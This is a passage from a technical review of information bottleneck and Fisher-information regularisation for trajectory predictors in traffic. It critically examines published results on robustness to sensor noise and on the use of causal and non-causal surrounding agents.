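Sampled mode does worse than no bottleneck in both columns. The noise that limits the information also adds error to the prediction, and at 1.45 bits this noise is about as large as the extra sensor noise it was meant to guard against.

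### Several directions

A track has many coordinates, so a code can keep some combinations of them and drop others. Chechik, Globerson and colleagues (2005) found the best code for jointly Gaussian X and Y in *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables*. It consists of weighted sums of the inputs, called directions, each with noise added. Canonical correlation analysis gives the same directions. This method finds the weighted sum of the inputs and the weighted sum of the outputs that correlate most strongly with each other, then repeats the search among sums uncorrelated with those already found.

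Write ρᵢ² for the squared correlation of direction i with its partner in the future. The code keeps the direction only if

β < ρᵢ²,

and it then keeps this many bits about it:

Iᵢ = ½ log₂ [ ρᵢ² (1 − β) / (β (1 − ρᵢ²)) ].

*Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method* (Galstyan, Tjalma and ten Wolde, 2025) uses this form, with a trade-off weight that works like β here. Chechik and colleagues put β on the other term, so their β is the inverse of the one used here.

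For the single coordinate above, these formulas give a response of (ρ² − β)/(1 − β). The 1.45 bits correspond to β ≈ 0.77. The response is still 0.92 at β = 0.5 and reaches zero at β = 0.96. For a well-measured quantity, increasing β therefore changes the response very little over most of its range, then reduces it sharply as β approaches ρ².

If the training measurements are perfectly clean, so that X = S = Y, ρ² is 1 and the response stays at 1 for every β below 1. Every bit about the input is then also a bit about the future, so dropping any of them would not improve the exact objective. (A network trained on squared error with a fixed s does compress in this case, to a response of 1 − βs², because its loss treats the future as uncertain by s.) In real traffic the future is uncertain even when the tracks are clean, and the amount of shrinkage depends on that uncertainty, not on the quality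 of the sensor at test time. With clean inputs and β = 0.5, the response falls by 25% if ρ² is 0.8 but by only 1% if ρ² is 0.99.

As β decreases from 1, directions enter the code one at a time, starting with the most relevant. Galstyan and colleagues give a simple rule for when the next one enters. All the capacity goes to the strongest direction until the useful information still available from it equals the total available from the next direction. The two then share any further capacity equally.

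Dropping whole directions of the input can make a predictor less sensitive to noise with little loss of accuracy. Suppose a predictor forecasts how far a car will travel along the road and how far it will move sideways. Both distances have a standard deviation of 1 m. The inputs are the car's forward and sideways movement over the last second. Forward movement has a standard deviation of 1 m and a squared correlation of 0.9 with future forward movement. Sideways movement within a lane has a standard deviation of only 0.1 m and a squared correlation of 0.05 with future sideways movement. The predictor is trained on clean tracks, but each input has 0.2 m of noise at test time.

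Without a bottleneck, the predictor multiplies the sideways movement by √0.05 · 1/0.1 ≈ 2.2, so the noise shifts the sideways forecast by about 0.45 m. With β = 0.1, the code drops the sideways movement, and the response to forward movement falls by only 1%. In mean mode, the squared error summed over both forecasts rises from 1.05 to 1.10 m² on clean inputs but falls from 1.29 to 1.14 m² on noisy ones, and the error that the noise adds falls by 85%. Errors in sampled mode are only about 0.01 m² higher. The trade-off is much better than in the one-coordinate case because the code drops an input that was nearly useless and strongly affected by noise.

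The bottleneck can drop a weak input only if that input predicts a part of the future that the strong inputs don't. If Y is a single number, there is only one combination of the inputs to keep, the ordinary best prediction of Y, and the bottleneck shrinks the response to every input by the same factor, however irrelevant some of them are. A path of several seconds consists of many numbers, so a trajectory predictor has more opportunity to drop weak inputs.

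Which inputs are weak also depends on how far ahead the forecast reaches. Galstyan and colleagues studied predicting the future position and velocity of a randomly driven weight on a spring from its current position and velocity. For very short forecasts, the leading direction is mostly the current position and contains three times as much predictive information as the other direction. With weak friction, position and velocity have equal weight in the leading direction for forecasts a quarter of an oscillation ahead, and velocity dominates it for forecasts near half an oscillation. Similarly, a car's current speed matters more for predicting its position six seconds ahead than half a second ahead.

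Real networks retain useless detail, and a bottleneck can remove it. In *On Predictive Information in RNNs*, Dong, Oktay and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step, on a similar spring with friction, chosen because the Gaussian solution gives the best possible code. Networks that had noise added to their internal state only during evaluation stored a good deal of information about the past that was irrelevant to the future. Networks trained with this noise came close to the optimum and, at the same noise level, kept more information about both the past and the future. Dong and colleagues did not corrupt the inputs, so their result concerns the code's efficiency and does not show whether training this way lowers the error on noisy inputs.

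### Rescaling the input

The sideways movement in the car example was worth dropping because it varied by only 0.1 m, half as much as the noise. Suppose it instead varies by 2 m, as it might for people walking across an open square, and its squared correlation with the future is still 0.05. The predictor then multiplies it by only 0.11, so 0.2 m of noise in it adds 0.0005 m² to the error, while dropping it adds 0.05 m². With β = 0.1, the bottleneck still drops it, because the rule compares β only with the squared correlation. The noisy error rises from 1.09 to 1.14 m².

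*Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2019) gives the general reason, which is that mutual information does not change when X is rescaled or put through any other smooth invertible map. For example, stretching one coordinate by a factor of a thousand changes neither I(X;T) nor I(Y;T). Sensor noise, however, has a definite size in metres, so it ruins features that vary by less than that and leaves larger ones almost intact. The standard objective does not distinguish the two kinds of feature unless the training data already contain the noise, which then lowers the correlation of the small features with the future.

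### The Fisher information penalty

Pensia and colleagues propose a penalty that does depend on scale. It measures how fast the distribution of the code changes as one moves the input:

Φ(T|X) = average of ‖∇ₓ log p(t|x)‖²,

where ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the input, and the average is over inputs x and codes t. Statisticians call this quantity Fisher information. If T = AX + ξ, with noise of variance 1 in each coordinate, then log p(t|x) is −½‖t − Ax‖² plus a constant. Its gradient is Aᵀξ, and the average squared length of that is

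Φ = ‖A‖²,

the sum of the squares of all entries of A. For this linear code, the penalty is the same as weight decay, the ordinary penalty on large weights. For a neural encoder with mean μ(x) and a fixed noise level σ, the formula becomes the average squared slope of μ, summed over all its inputs and outputs and divided by σ².

Φ also measures how sensitive the code is to input noise. Adding Gaussian noise of small variance δ to the input reduces the information the code shares with the input by δΦ/2 nats. Shifting the input by a small distance ε changes the distribution of the code by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most ε²Φ/2. Pensia and colleagues state this as an equality in every direction. But for T = AX + ξ, a shift of ε along a unit vector u gives a divergence of ε²‖Au‖²/2, which depends on the direction, so ε²Φ/2 is only an upper bound. Pensia and colleagues also prove that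 no prediction computed from T can have a higher Φ than T. This result applies to sampled mode but not to mean mode, where the code has no noise.

When the prediction term is squared error and all inputs have the same variance, the Fisher penalty leads to a rule much like the one above: the code keeps a direction only if that direction's squared covariance with the future exceeds the penalty weight. Unlike correlation, covariance depends on scale. In the car example, where each input can be treated separately, the squared covariance of sideways movement with the future is 0.0005 if the movement varies by 0.1 m and 0.2 if it varies by 2 m. A penalty weight of 0.01 therefore gives the desired result, dropping sideways movement in the first case and keeping it in the second. It keeps forward movement in both.

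A drawback is that Φ depends on the choice of units. It treats a one-unit shift in any input as equally likely, so if a predictor takes positions in metres and headings in radians, each input needs to be rescaled by its expected error.

The two penalties are related in one direction only. For an input with p coordinates, Pensia and colleagues prove, in nats,

I(X;T) ≤ H(X) − (p/2) log [ 2πe p / (Φ + J) ],

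where H(X) is the entropy of the input and J measures how sharply the input's own distribution varies. If Φ is bounded, so is I(X;T), and a code that responds gently to its input is automatically a compressed one. For a single Gaussian coordinate with variance V, the right-hand side is ½ log(1 + VΦ), which is exactly I(X;T).

The converse fails because a low I(X;T), even a correctly estimated one, is compatible with extreme sensitivity. In the same formula, one bit requires VΦ = 3, so Φ is 3 if the coordinate varies by 1 m but 30,000 if it varies by 1 cm. Similarly, a yes-or-no code that flips when a car crosses some line never contains more than one bit, yet its Φ grows without limit as the flip becomes sharper.

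An experiment with images illustrates the difference. In *ITSA*, Chuah, Tennakoon and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on handwritten digits with a black background and tested them on digits with coloured patches behind them. An ordinary network recognised 40.9% of the coloured digits. The standard information bottleneck had the best accuracy on the original digits, 99.0%, but recognised only 21.8% of the coloured ones. A network trained with the Fisher penalty recognised 52.8%. The experiment shows that compressing a representation can make a network more fragile, but it provides little evidence about tracks because a new background is a very different disturbance from position error.

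Training with Φ requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for large inputs. Chuah and colleagues therefore move each input a small step along the gradient of its code and penalise the distance between the old code and the new one. This method scored 56.9%. It works with a code that has no noise, but a network can lower the penalty by shrinking its whole code, a weakness it shares with the fixed-width kernel measures but not with Φ.

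### Losses computed on clean tracks

A more basic limit is that a loss that depends only on a network's outputs for clean straight tracks cannot be lower for the fitted line than for the two-point rule, whatever the value of β. The two rules forecast the same path for a pedestrian on these tracks. Suppose one network implements the two-point rule and another the fitted line, and both add the same noise to the forecast to form T. Each clean track then gives the same distribution of codes in both networks, so I(X;T), I(Y;T) and prediction error are equal, as are any estimates of them from a batch of clean tracks.

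The networks differ only in how they respond to scatter around a straight line. Clean straight tracks have no scatter, so a strong response to scatter adds no bits of information to the code and is not penalised.

Amjad and Geiger made the same argument for classifiers. In one of their examples, two networks compute the same function on all inputs that can occur in the data, but one has sharp jumps just outside the range of those inputs. The bottleneck objective is the same for both networks, even though noise pushes inputs into the region with the jumps. In another example, a classifier that uses only the informative feature has the same objective value as one that adds a second feature to it, although a small error in the inputs can cause only the latter to misclassify. They note that this still holds for an objective computed from a finite dataset.

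The Fisher penalty avoids this problem because it depends on the network's slope at each clean track, including the slope in directions that no clean track takes. With the forecast plus unit noise as the code, Φ is the sum of the squared weights on the eight positions, which is 13² + 12² = 313 for the two-point rule and about 5.8 for the fitted line. Φ is also the factor by which each rule multiplies the variance of the sensor noise, so here the penalty measures the effect of that noise exactly, without needing any noisy tracks.

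Real clean tracks are not perfectly straight, so the rules differ a little on them and a bottleneck may favour one. Which one depends on how people walk, and if they often change pace, the latest step is the most informative. Even when a loss has many equally good solutions, the solution reached depends on the training procedure. A linear predictor that starts from zero weights and learns from straight tracks by gradient descent arrives at the fitted line, because every update is a combination of straight tracks and so are the weights of the fitted-line rule. A neural network may not do the same. The pedestrian predictors that Schöller and colleagues examined relied mainly on the latest step.

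### Predictive and causal directions

In *The Predictive-Causal Gap*, Liu (2026) makes the broader claim that training for prediction leads a network to encode a system's surroundings instead of the system itself, and that an information bottleneck does not correct this. The claim depends heavily on its assumptions, but if it held for traffic, a predictor would tend to track the surrounding agents and lose information about the target agent.

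Liu's main example has a system variable s and an environment variable e, which change at each step according to

s′ = 0.05 s − 0.9 e + noise,  e′ = 0.98 e + noise,

with noise variances of 0.05 and 0.10. The code is a single weighted sum of s and e, whose squared weights must add up to one. The loss is the squared error in predicting the code's own next value from its current value. With s alone as the code, the error is 0.174, and with e alone it is 0.100. The best code mixes the two almost equally and has an error of 0.074.

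However, s and e have a correlation of −0.97 in this example, so their sum hardly varies. The variance of the supposedly best code is also about 0.074, compared with 2.3 for s. The error is therefore nearly 100% of the variance for this code, but only about 7.5% for s. The code's current value is useless for predicting its next one, and its error is low only because the code is nearly constant. A trajectory predictor cannot lower its loss in this way because it has to forecast positions in metres.

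Liu's analysis also uses an unusual bottleneck penalty, β times the logarithm of the code's variance. This tracks I(X;T) only if one adds a small, fixed amount of noise to the code. When the weights must sum to a fixed total, the penalty favours the same nearly constant mixture, so it is not surprising that it doesn't help.

Liu also trained 2,695 small neural networks on systems of this kind. On average, 49% of their codes' sensitivity was to the system variable and the rest to the environment. Their prediction error was 99.3% lower than that of the best linear code. However, the loss is again the error in predicting a code's own next value, which a network can reduce by shrinking the code unless its scale is fixed. In a further experiment with recurrent networks, a change in the environment raised the median error by 82% for networks that predicted both variables but had no effect on the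 median error for those that predicted only the system. Part of this gap is expected because the change made the environment noisier, and only the networks that predicted both variables had to predict the environment.

Liu's supplement contains a case closer to trajectory prediction, in which the target is fixed as the next value of s. The error is 0.174 for a code made from s and 0.050 for one made almost entirely from e. Favouring the environment, e, is justified here because it largely determines what s does next, just as a braking car largely determines what the car behind it does.

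This case still poses a problem when the input is noisy. The best code has a squared correlation of 0.98 with the target, so a bottleneck trained on clean data keeps it for almost any β. That code multiplies every error in e by 0.9. If the sensor measures s perfectly but e with an error of more than about 0.4, a quarter of e's standard deviation, the code made from s becomes the better choice, but a bottleneck trained on clean tracks would still rely on e. Such a difference in quality is realistic in traffic, where Salehi and colleagues considered position errors of up to 2 m for vehicles reported only by radio.

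## Compressing what the model takes from surrounding road users

A predictor may do better if it takes less information from a car whose position is badly measured. Jost and colleagues tried this on real traffic data. They added a conditional bottleneck to five published predictors to limit what each one takes from surrounding agents. Their study is the main direct evidence on whether such a bottleneck makes vehicle predictors less sensitive to noise. They also argue that current predictors make poor use of surrounding agents.

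### Agents that help and agents that harm

The obvious way to measure what a surrounding agent contributes is to delete it and see how the error changes. This fails when agents duplicate each other. If two pedestrians block the road, deleting either one changes nothing, although together they matter a great deal. Jost and colleagues therefore used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's result among its members. Start from a scene that contains only the target agent, add the surrounding agents one by one in random order, and note how much the error changes when agent i arrives. The Shapley value of i is the average of that change over all possible orders:

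φᵢ = average of [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where S is the set of agents added before i, and v(S) is the error when the predictor sees only the target and the agents in S.

Suppose the error is 1.10 with no surrounding agents, 1.00 with car A alone, 1.12 with car B alone and 1.05 with both. Car A lowers the error by 0.10 if it is added first and by 0.07 if it is added second, so its value is the average, −0.085. Car B raises the error by 0.02 or 0.05, so its value is +0.035. The two values add up to −0.05, the total effect of both cars. With many agents there are too many orders to try, so Jost and colleagues sampled some at random. They used the negative log-likelihood as the error, which is low when the predictor gives the true path a high probability.

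Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, had already applied Shapley values to an earlier generation of predictors. On common pedestrian benchmarks and the nuScenes driving dataset, those predictors relied on the target's own past and made almost no use of its neighbours. On sports data, where players constantly react to each other, the same designs did use the neighbours. In newer predictors, Jost and colleagues found that individual agents change the forecast considerably, but their helpful and harmful effects nearly cancel.

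For QEANet, one of the two nuScenes predictors that Jost and colleagues studied, the minADE over ten paths is 1.116 m without surrounding agents and 1.053 m with all of them. It falls to 0.961 m with only the agents whose Shapley value is negative, called Super Agents. Including the remaining agents, the Confounding Agents of the paper's title, therefore removes more than half of the improvement over using no surrounding agents.

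However, this selection relies on hindsight, because computing the Shapley values requires the true future. Suppose a scene has 20 surrounding agents, and each randomly raises or lowers the error by 0.02 m without carrying any information about the target. The shifts cancel on average, so the error is about the same with all agents as with none. But someone who knows the true path can keep only the ten or so agents that happened to help, which lowers the error by about 0.2 m. The low error with Super Agents is good evidence that the forecast reacts to many agents, but even a better filter could not reach that error without knowing the future.

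Whether a surrounding agent helps or harms a prediction seems to depend largely on accidents of training. Jost and colleagues trained QEANet five times from different random seeds. The same agents helped or harmed each time they ran a given trained network, but agreement between networks on which agents helped was close to chance. If the harmful agents were misleading in themselves, they should have caused harm across the networks. The harm was also much smaller on the training scenes than on the validation scenes, which points to overfitting. A penalty that limits how much the network can extract from surrounding agents is a reasonable response to overfitting, whether or not the tracks contain noise.

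### The place of the bottleneck

The bottleneck compresses only the encodings of surrounding agents, conditioned on the encoding of the target's track. The target's encoding also goes directly to the interaction stage, so any noise it carries there bypasses the bottleneck.

QEANet and LAformer predict paths on nuScenes. Jost and colleagues trained MTR and EDA on only 20% of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset to save computation, but they trained BeTop, which forecasts two interacting agents jointly, on the full dataset. They trained each version with five random seeds, or three for BeTop, and report the mean and standard deviation across seeds.

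They do not report which values of β their search between 0.01 and 100 selected, or how many bits the codes retained, so it is unclear how strongly the bottleneck compressed its input. They also do not say which scenes they used for the search. If they measured the errors on the same scenes, the results slightly favour the bottleneck, because the plain predictors had no extra setting to tune.

### The noise test

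Jost and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the input trajectories of the two nuScenes predictors only. The table gives Abs(Δ), the change in minADE over ten paths, as a percentage.

| Predictor | Noise level 0.2 | Noise level 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| QEANet | 0.75% ± 0.07 | 1.48% ± 0.15 |
| QEANet with bottleneck | 0.72% ± 0.05 | 1.33% ± 0.15 |
| LAformer | 1.06% ± 0.06 | 2.06% ± 0.10 |
| LAformer with bottleneck | 0.35% ± 0.12 | 0.71% ± 0.24 |

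The bottleneck removed about two thirds of LAformer's sensitivity at both noise levels, far more than differences between seeds can explain. The reduction for QEANet was small. It was about 1.6 times its standard error at level 0.4 and less than one standard error at level 0.2, so five seeds are not enough to establish that QEANet became less sensitive.

Jost and colleagues leave out several details of the test, including the unit of the noise levels. If 0.2 and 0.4 are in metres, the effects are surprisingly small, because noise of 0.4 changes the error by 2% or less. Salehi and colleagues found that sensor noise of at most 0.14 m raised the minADE of DeMo++ by 41%, though on another dataset. In the pedestrian example, 0.2 m of noise gave even the fitted line an error of 0.6 m. The levels may refer to rescaled coordinates, or the predictors may rely on inputs that had no added noise.

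Another explanation is that the noise affected only the surrounding agents. The paper mentions "input trajectories" without specifying whose. If the target's track was also noisy, the result for LAformer is hard to explain, because noise on that track can bypass the bottleneck, yet total sensitivity fell from 2.06% to 0.71%. The target's track, normally the most informative input, would have to account for very little of the original sensitivity.

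Jost and colleagues do not state the normalisation explicitly either, but they take the measure from Roelofs and colleagues, who divide Abs(Δ) by the same model's clean minADE. If Jost and colleagues do the same, noise at level 0.4 changes LAformer's error by 2.0 cm without the bottleneck and 0.7 cm with it, and QEANet's error by 1.6 cm without it and 1.4 cm with it.

### LAformer is less sensitive but still less accurate

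Changes this small have to be set against the clean errors, which the next table gives in metres, again as minADE over ten paths.

| Predictor | All agents | No surrounding agents | Super Agents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | 1.053 | 1.116 | 0.961 |
| QEANet with bottleneck | 1.042 | 1.109 | 0.977 |
| LAformer | 0.948 | 1.024 | 0.882 |
| LAformer with bottleneck | 0.985 | 1.032 | 0.924 |

The bottleneck raised the clean error of LAformer by 3.7 cm, nearly twice the largest effect of the noise. Jost and colleagues do not report average errors on noisy inputs, but one can put limits on them, since the average error cannot change by more than Abs(Δ). At level 0.4, plain LAformer has an error of at most

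0.948 × (1 + 0.0206) ≈ 0.968 m,

and LAformer with the bottleneck has an error of at least

0.985 × (1 − 0.0071) ≈ 0.978 m.

So even if the noise made things worse for the plain predictor in every scene and better for the regularised one in every scene, the plain predictor would still be more accurate. Dividing both changes by the clean error of the plain predictor gives the same limits to three decimals. (They would not hold if the percentages were averages of separate ratios for each scene, which is not how Roelofs and colleagues define them.)

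More noise could eventually reverse the order. Sensitivity roughly doubled for both versions when the noise doubled. If it keeps growing at this rate, and every change is an increase in error, the two versions would be equally accurate at a noise level of about 1.2, three times the highest level tested. The crossover is probably at a higher noise level, because increases and decreases in error tend to cancel in the average. For example, when Roelofs and colleagues deleted irrelevant agents from the input of the predictor MultiPath++, Abs(Δ) was 0.141 m but the average error rose by only 0.019 m.

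QEANet's clean error fell by 1.1 cm with the bottleneck, about 1.3 standard errors. Its error on noisy inputs is probably also slightly lower, but the limits for the two versions overlap. Any advantage on noisy inputs comes mostly from the lower clean error, since the effect of the noise differs by less than 2 mm between versions. Jost and colleagues note that QEANet improved by a similar amount when they removed all surrounding agents. They conclude that the benefit does not come from making better use of those agents, and suggest that the bottleneck makes the predictor more robust in general.

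LAformer's sensitivity may be lower with the bottleneck partly because the model uses surrounding agents less. Including them lowered its error by 0.076 m (from 1.024 to 0.948) without the bottleneck, but by only 0.047 m, or 38% less, with it. The regularised version's negative log-likelihood was actually better (lower) without surrounding agents, at 34.0, than with them, at 35.7. A predictor that relies less on a noisy input is bound to react less to its noise, and the constant predictor, which uses no input, had zero sensitivity.

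As a crude test of how much of the bottleneck's effect could come from ignoring surrounding agents, suppose plain LAformer ignored all of them in a random 49% of scenes. Its average clean error would then be 0.985 m, the same as with the bottleneck. If the noise affects only surrounding agents, it has no effect in those scenes, and Abs(Δ) falls from 2.0 to 1.0 cm. With the bottleneck it fell to 0.7 cm, with a standard deviation of 0.24 cm between seeds. The bottleneck therefore seems to have done somewhat better than randomly ignoring the other agents, though that alone would achieve more than two thirds of the reduction. A version of LAformer trained without surrounding agents would probably have an error below 1.024 m, which would make the crude alternative stronger. But if the noise also affected the target's track, ignoring the other agents would remove less of the sensitivity, and the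 bottleneck would compare better.

*LAformer* (2024) describes a predictor that continuously estimates how well the lanes of a detailed map fit the target's motion, then refines its first set of paths in a second stage. Jost and colleagues attribute LAformer's poor results on clean inputs to this focus on lanes, which they suggest leaves it less use for surrounding agents. But by their own measurements, LAformer gained more from surrounding agents than QEANet did, 0.076 m against 0.063 m. The difference is larger with minADE over five paths, 0.309 m against 0.114 m. An equally plausible explanation is that LAformer had more useful information to lose.

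### Clean results on the Waymo data

Without noise or other disturbance, the bottleneck improved both predictors trained on a fifth of the Waymo data and made BeTop slightly worse.

| Predictor | minADE (m) | minFDE (m) | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 0.673 ± 0.003 | 1.377 | 16.8% |
| MTR with bottleneck | 0.664 ± 0.003 | 1.354 | 16.4% |
| EDA | 0.654 ± 0.004 | 1.365 | 15.1% |
| EDA with bottleneck | 0.640 ± 0.006 | 1.334 | 14.7% |
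| BeTop | 0.988 ± 0.002 | 2.267 | 29.8% |
| BeTop with bottleneck | 1.018 ± 0.023 | 2.335 | 31.8% |

The improvements of 1.3% for MTR and 2.1% for EDA are small but more than four times their standard errors. The miss rate fell along with the distances, so the bottleneck did not improve accuracy by bunching the paths together. BeTop's minADE rose by 3%, with only three seeds per version.

The difference may be due to the amount of training data. Regularisation usually helps most when data are scarce, and BeTop was the only one of the three to have the full dataset. BeTop also has a different design and task, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether data is the reason. Roelofs and colleagues, however, found that training MultiPath++ on all of the Waymo training scenes instead of 20% lowered its minADE from 1.04 to 0.90 m, and its sensitivity to the removal of irrelevant agents from 37%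 to 25%. These gains are much larger than those from the bottleneck, so some of the bottleneck's benefit to MTR and EDA might disappear with the full data.

Jost and colleagues also repeated the Shapley analysis for MTR and EDA, on scenes with at most 24 agents. They report that the bottleneck almost eliminated the gap between using all agents and using only Super Agents. Without the bottleneck, the gap was already only 0.005 m for MTR and 0.006 m for EDA, compared with 0.092 m for QEANet, so surrounding agents had done little harm to the two Waymo predictors.

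They also write that both predictors benefited more from seeing surrounding agents, which would mean a more selective use of context. Their table does not support this for MTR, where the benefit shrank from 0.193 to 0.172 m. For EDA, it rose from 0.168 to 0.171 m. The errors without surrounding agents vary by 0.04 to 0.09 m between seeds, so neither change means much.

### Deleting causal and non-causal agents

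The noise test did not include MTR and EDA. Jost and colleagues instead tested these models by deleting road users, using the human labels from Roelofs and colleagues. Five people labelled each recording, and a road user counts as causal if any of them marked it. By this standard, 13% of road users are causal on average.

The table gives Abs(Δ) as a percentage of the clean minADE.

| Predictor | Causal agents removed | Non-causal agents removed |
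|---|---|---|
| MTR | 61.7% ± 6.3 | 12.7% ± 1.7 |
| MTR with bottleneck | 58.1% ± 1.0 | 11.6% ± 0.3 |
| EDA | 72.7% ± 1.5 | 17.0% ± 0.4 |
| EDA with bottleneck | 65.6% ± 4.7 | 14.8% ± 0.7 |

All four numbers fell, by 6% to 13% of their original values, though for MTR the differences are within about 1.5 standard errors.

Roelofs and colleagues obtained a similar reduction by training MultiPath++ on scenes from which they had randomly dropped some of the stationary agents, mostly parked cars. The model's sensitivity to removing non-causal agents fell from 25.1% to 22.3%, and its clean minADE fell from 0.900 to 0.819 m. Dropping surrounding agents whether or not they were moving reduced the sensitivity to 22.0% but raised the clean minADE to 0.948 m. Neither method requires labels or a change to the network.

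The non-causal test is less clear-cut than it sounds. It removes most of the traffic at once, and the near-empty scenes may be unlike anything in the training data. When Roelofs and colleagues removed only as many non-causal agents as there were causal ones, the average Abs(Δ) over six models dropped from 0.131 to 0.051 m. Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, add that agents which don't matter individually may matter as a group. In their simulated crowds, a pedestrian often took a different path when more than two non-causal neighbours were removed. The labels also leave out indirect influence by design. If the recording car was behind a queue of five cars, labellers were expected to mark only the one directly in front, although braking by the first car would eventually affect the recording car.

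### Less sensitivity to causal agents is not always better

Jost and colleagues treat a smaller change as better in both removal tests, which is questionable for causal agents. If the car ahead is braking, deleting it from the scene should lead a good predictor to forecast that the target will drive on. But the test still compares the forecast with the recorded path, on which the target braked. The error therefore rises because the predictor responded to the car ahead, while a predictor that ignores other cars shows zero change, the best possible score. Roelofs and colleagues included this test to check that models do react to causal agents.

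The same test can also be interpreted as a sensor failure, where an agent is missing from the input because the car did not detect it. If the missing agent is the car ahead of the target, the target still brakes for it, and the recorded path is still the correct prediction. A predictor is safer if it can cope with the missing car, for example by inferring from the target's deceleration that something is in the way. Abs(Δ) does not distinguish a predictor that can do this from one that simply ignores other cars.

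Simulation avoids the ambiguity because one can run the same scene again without the agent and see what would really have happened. Rahimi and colleagues did this with a simulator of walking pedestrians. For each surrounding agent i, let Eᵢ be the average distance between the target's true paths with and without i, and Êᵢ the same distance between the two predicted paths. Their measure, the average causal error, is

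ACE = (1/K) Σᵢ |Êᵢ − Eᵢ|,

where K is here the number of surrounding agents. A predictor that ignores everyone gets a good score for irrelevant agents but a bad one for relevant agents.

The six predictors tested had errors of 0.02 to 0.05 m for non-causal agents, 0.33 to 0.72 m for agents with a direct influence, and 0.35 to 0.72 m for agents with an indirect influence. The strongest predictor mostly underestimated the direct and indirect influences. For such a predictor, a penalty that lowers the response to causal agents makes the underestimation worse. These predictors were small networks tested on artificial crowds, and nobody has measured whether MTR and EDA also underestimate the influence of other vehicles.

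Rahimi and colleagues propose a training term that works on individual agents rather than on the total amount of information. It compares the network's representation of a scene with and without each agent, and trains the network so that agents with a larger true effect change the representation more. The true effects come from a simulator, while the main prediction task uses real data. On basketball tracks, the term lowered the average error from 0.562 to 0.544 m.

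If the bottleneck specifically filtered out irrelevant agents, sensitivity in the removal tests should have fallen much more for non-causal agents than for causal ones, whether or not lower sensitivity is better. The ratio of causal to non-causal sensitivity rose only from 4.9 to 5.0 for MTR and from 4.3 to 4.4 for EDA, so the bottleneck reduced the response to both groups by nearly the same proportion. Roelofs and colleagues had noticed something similar in a predictor called Wayformer, whose set of paths changed least both when they removed non-causal agents and when they removed causal ones.

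The Shapley values for MTR are slightly more favourable. With the bottleneck, the average value for causal agents that helped in all five training runs fell from about −0.5 to about −3, meaning that these agents helped more. However, the number of such agents did not rise, the training runs still disagreed, and agreement on non-causal agents stayed at chance level. Jost and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck "does not solve this core problem" and leaves the predictors no better at distinguishing causal from non-causal agents. They present it as a general regulariser and a starting point for further work.

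### Closing links between agents

Two other methods try to make the selection explicit. Their developers tested both by removing non-causal agents, without adding random noise to the tracks, so the results are evidence about filtering agents and only indirectly about noise.

Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues (2024), in *Curb Your Attention*, built a predictor called CRiTIC on top of MTR. A separate network reads the encoded tracks and gives each pair of agents a link aᵢⱼ between 0 and 1, depending on whether agent j appears to influence agent i. These links control the attention layers. In ordinary attention, agent i receives a weighted sum of vectors vⱼ from the others, with weights wᵢⱼ. In CRiTIC it receives

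Σⱼ wᵢⱼ [ aᵢⱼ vⱼ + α (1 − aᵢⱼ) nⱼ ],

where nⱼ is random noise and α sets its strength. A link of 1 lets the information through, and a link of 0 replaces it with noise during training, much as Lee and colleagues did with atoms in a molecule. At test time α is zero, and a closed link transmits nothing.

To stop the network from simply opening every link, a penalty compares the probability of an open link, q, with a preset probability p:

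q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

This is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for a variable with two values. If p is 0.1, a link with an even chance of being open has a divergence of 0.51 nats. During training, the network also has to reconstruct hidden parts of some tracks from the agents linked to them, which helps it find the right links. After training, one can choose how many links to keep by adjusting a threshold.

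Pourkeshavarz, Zhang and Rasouli (2024), in *CaDeT*, don't penalise information at all. Their predictor computes attention twice, once with the usual scores and once with the signs of the scores reversed, so that whatever gets a high weight in one version gets a low weight in the other. The first version is supposed to collect causal features and the second spurious ones. During training, the method shifts and rescales the spurious features at random, by amounts typical of the variation within a batch, and computes the prediction loss L for many such changes. The full loss is

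L(causal features only) + λ · variance of L over the random changes.

The variance is zero if the spurious features make no difference to the forecast. At test time the predictor uses only the causal features.

The table compares the results when the recording car is the only target and all non-causal agents are missing from the input. The percentages for CRiTIC are the shares of links that remain open.

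| Predictor | Clean minADE (m) | minADE after removal (m) | Abs(Δ) (m) | Relative to clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 0.339 | 0.360 | 0.073 | 21.5% |
| CRiTIC, 20% of links | 0.362 | 0.380 | 0.058 | 16.0% |
| CRiTIC, 4% of links | 0.389 | 0.399 | 0.039 | 9.9% |
| CaDeT | 0.253 | 0.254 | 0.026 | 10% |

(MTR has a sensitivity of 12.7% in the tests by Jost and colleagues and 21.5% here, so the percentages are not comparable between the two set-ups.)

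CRiTIC shows the same pattern as LAformer. With 4% of links, it is less than half as sensitive as MTR but less accurate, both on clean scenes and on scenes with agents removed, where its error is 0.399 m against MTR's 0.360 m. Keeping more links makes it more accurate and more sensitive. Ahmadi and colleagues advise judging robustness in this test together with how much the model uses other agents. On the standard Waymo benchmark, where the targets include other road users, CRiTIC and MTR were about equally accurate, with a minADE of 0.603 m and 0.605 m respectively.

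Unlike the conditional bottleneck, CRiTIC shows some ability to pick out the causal agents. Compared with the human labels, its links scored 0.37 for area under the precision–recall curve. Random guessing would score about 0.13, the share of agents that are causal, and a perfect match 1. Most of the gain in robustness came from the network that assigns the links. Removing it raised the sensitivity from about 15% to 24% and slightly lowered the error on clean inputs.

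Closing the link to an agent with a noisy track stops errors in that agent's position from reaching the forecast through the attention layers. However, the network that assigns the links still takes the noisy tracks as input, so it might open or close the wrong links. A test with noise would show which effect is larger.

CaDeT is the only one of these methods that clearly beats MTR on both accuracy and sensitivity. But it is a complete predictor with its own encoder, not an addition to MTR, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of separating the features. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues also tested versions with individual parts removed, but for these they report only errors on clean inputs from Argoverse 2, where the full method lowered minADE from 0.93 to 0.71 m.

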